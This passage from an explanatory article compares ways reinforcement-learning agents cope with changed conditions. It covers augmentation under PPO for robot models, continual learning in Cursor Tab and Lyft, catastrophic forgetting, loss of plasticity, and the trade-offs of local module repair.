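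Adding augmentation to PPO helped further when only the critic, which estimates future reward, received images blended with photographs. π0.5 then reached 82 per cent success on changed images and 98 per cent on ordinary ones. When the actor, which chooses the movements, also received the blended images, success fell almost to zero.

Grooten and Vanschoren suspect that PPO's clipping caused this collapse. Suppose the robot chose an action with probability 0.5 after seeing the clean image, but the blended image gives that action a probability of 0.2. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.4, which is outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 even though no weight has changed.

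The best augmentation also differed between models. Blending photographs didn't change the average for GR00T N1.5, another VLA, but shifting its images raised it from 66 to 76 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

PPO trained only the critic and the part of the model that produces movements, while the vision and language network stayed frozen. Even so, π0.5's success with a moved camera rose from 17 to 46 per cent. This matters for local repair because it shows that a failure that appears when the image changes can be partly reduced without retraining vision.

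### Agents that never stop learning

All these methods try to prepare the agent before anything changes. Behdin and colleagues argue that no finite training can prepare an agent for a world much more complex than itself, and they want deployed agents with a reliable reward to keep learning. They make an exception for problems where a fixed policy is good enough, such as checkers, which a program has solved completely.

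In the simplest demonstration, friction builds up in a pendulum's joint. A fixed policy eventually fails, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance.

Behdin and colleagues' first commercial example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. It is trained with a policy-gradient method, which needs data from the current policy, so each update makes the old data less useful. Cursor therefore collects new data and releases an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. They report that the updated model showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

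They don't compare it with a frozen copy of the same model, so some of the gain could come from having learned from real users at all, rather than from continuing to learn. A system can also raise its acceptance rate by withholding doubtful suggestions, though programmers may prefer that.

The second example is Lyft, which in 2021 began using incoming results to update how it matched drivers with passengers. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft tested the system by alternating between matching policies and comparing the results, which is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

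Neither system plays from pixels, and both get a lot of feedback. Cursor Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests between updates, whereas a household robot might attempt a few dozen tasks in a day. Reward can also become scarce just when the agent needs it to learn, as when a Breakout agent misses nearly every red ball. In Gamrian and Goldberg's altered Breakout, continuing to train the old agent took longer than training a new one.

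### What continual learning costs

Updating shared weights for a new situation can make an agent worse at an old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. When researchers fine-tuned a whole walking controller for heavier torsos, it lost 20 to 50 points with the ordinary torso. Forgetting does little harm if the old situation never returns, but a robot that works by day and by night might have to relearn each condition repeatedly.

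A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This can happen when units stop responding to their inputs. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, 2x + b), with inputs x between 0 and 1. If a large update pushes b to −3, the unit outputs zero for every input. Small changes to its weights then don't change the output, so the gradient is zero and training can't correct them. If this happens to many units, the network has fewer left to learn with.

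Behdin and colleagues regard forgetting and loss of plasticity as weaknesses of neural networks rather than reasons to stop learning. The distinction is fair, but anyone who deploys a neural network still has to deal with both problems.

The third problem is checking a system that keeps changing. At Cursor's pace of 12 to 16 new versions a day, the version in a day-long safety test would be replaced before the test finished. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can also become unsafe as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. A fallback is less useful if the world has changed so much that the old policy no longer works. A faulty sensor could corrupt the reward as well as the image.

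### How they compare with changing one module

The table sets these approaches beside local repair.

| Approach | New experience needed after a change | Performance in the original setting | Changes it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training | None | Sometimes lower with strong augmentation | Those close to the variations in training |
| Frozen pretrained encoder | None | Little or no loss in the robot-arm tests | Mainly colours, textures and backgrounds |
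| Large robot model | None, or extra demonstrations | Often above 90% on LIBERO | Lighting and backgrounds more reliably than camera or object positions |
| Continual learning | As much as relearning takes | Old skills may fade | Any that the agent can learn from reward |
| Local repair | From 50 samples to a full training run | Unchanged if the old module is kept | Those that the replaced module can correct |

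One clear advantage of broader training is that the agent can cope with the first changed frame, whereas local repair can begin only after a person or system notices the change. For a self-driving car, the failures before the repair may matter more than the cost of retraining.

The approaches also differ in when they require work. Varied training and large models need a lot of data and computing at the start, but the same model can then handle many changes. Local repair needs little at first, but some work each time something changes. It is therefore most attractive when changes are rare, hard to predict and easy to trace to one module.

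The figure of 50 samples comes from AdaRL, which had already trained on several versions of Pong, so the local repair that needed the fewest samples still depended on broad training.

No experiment described here compares a broadly trained agent, a continual learner and a locally repaired agent on the same change with the same amount of new experience. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much broader training reduces the need for repair, or how much it just makes each repair easier.
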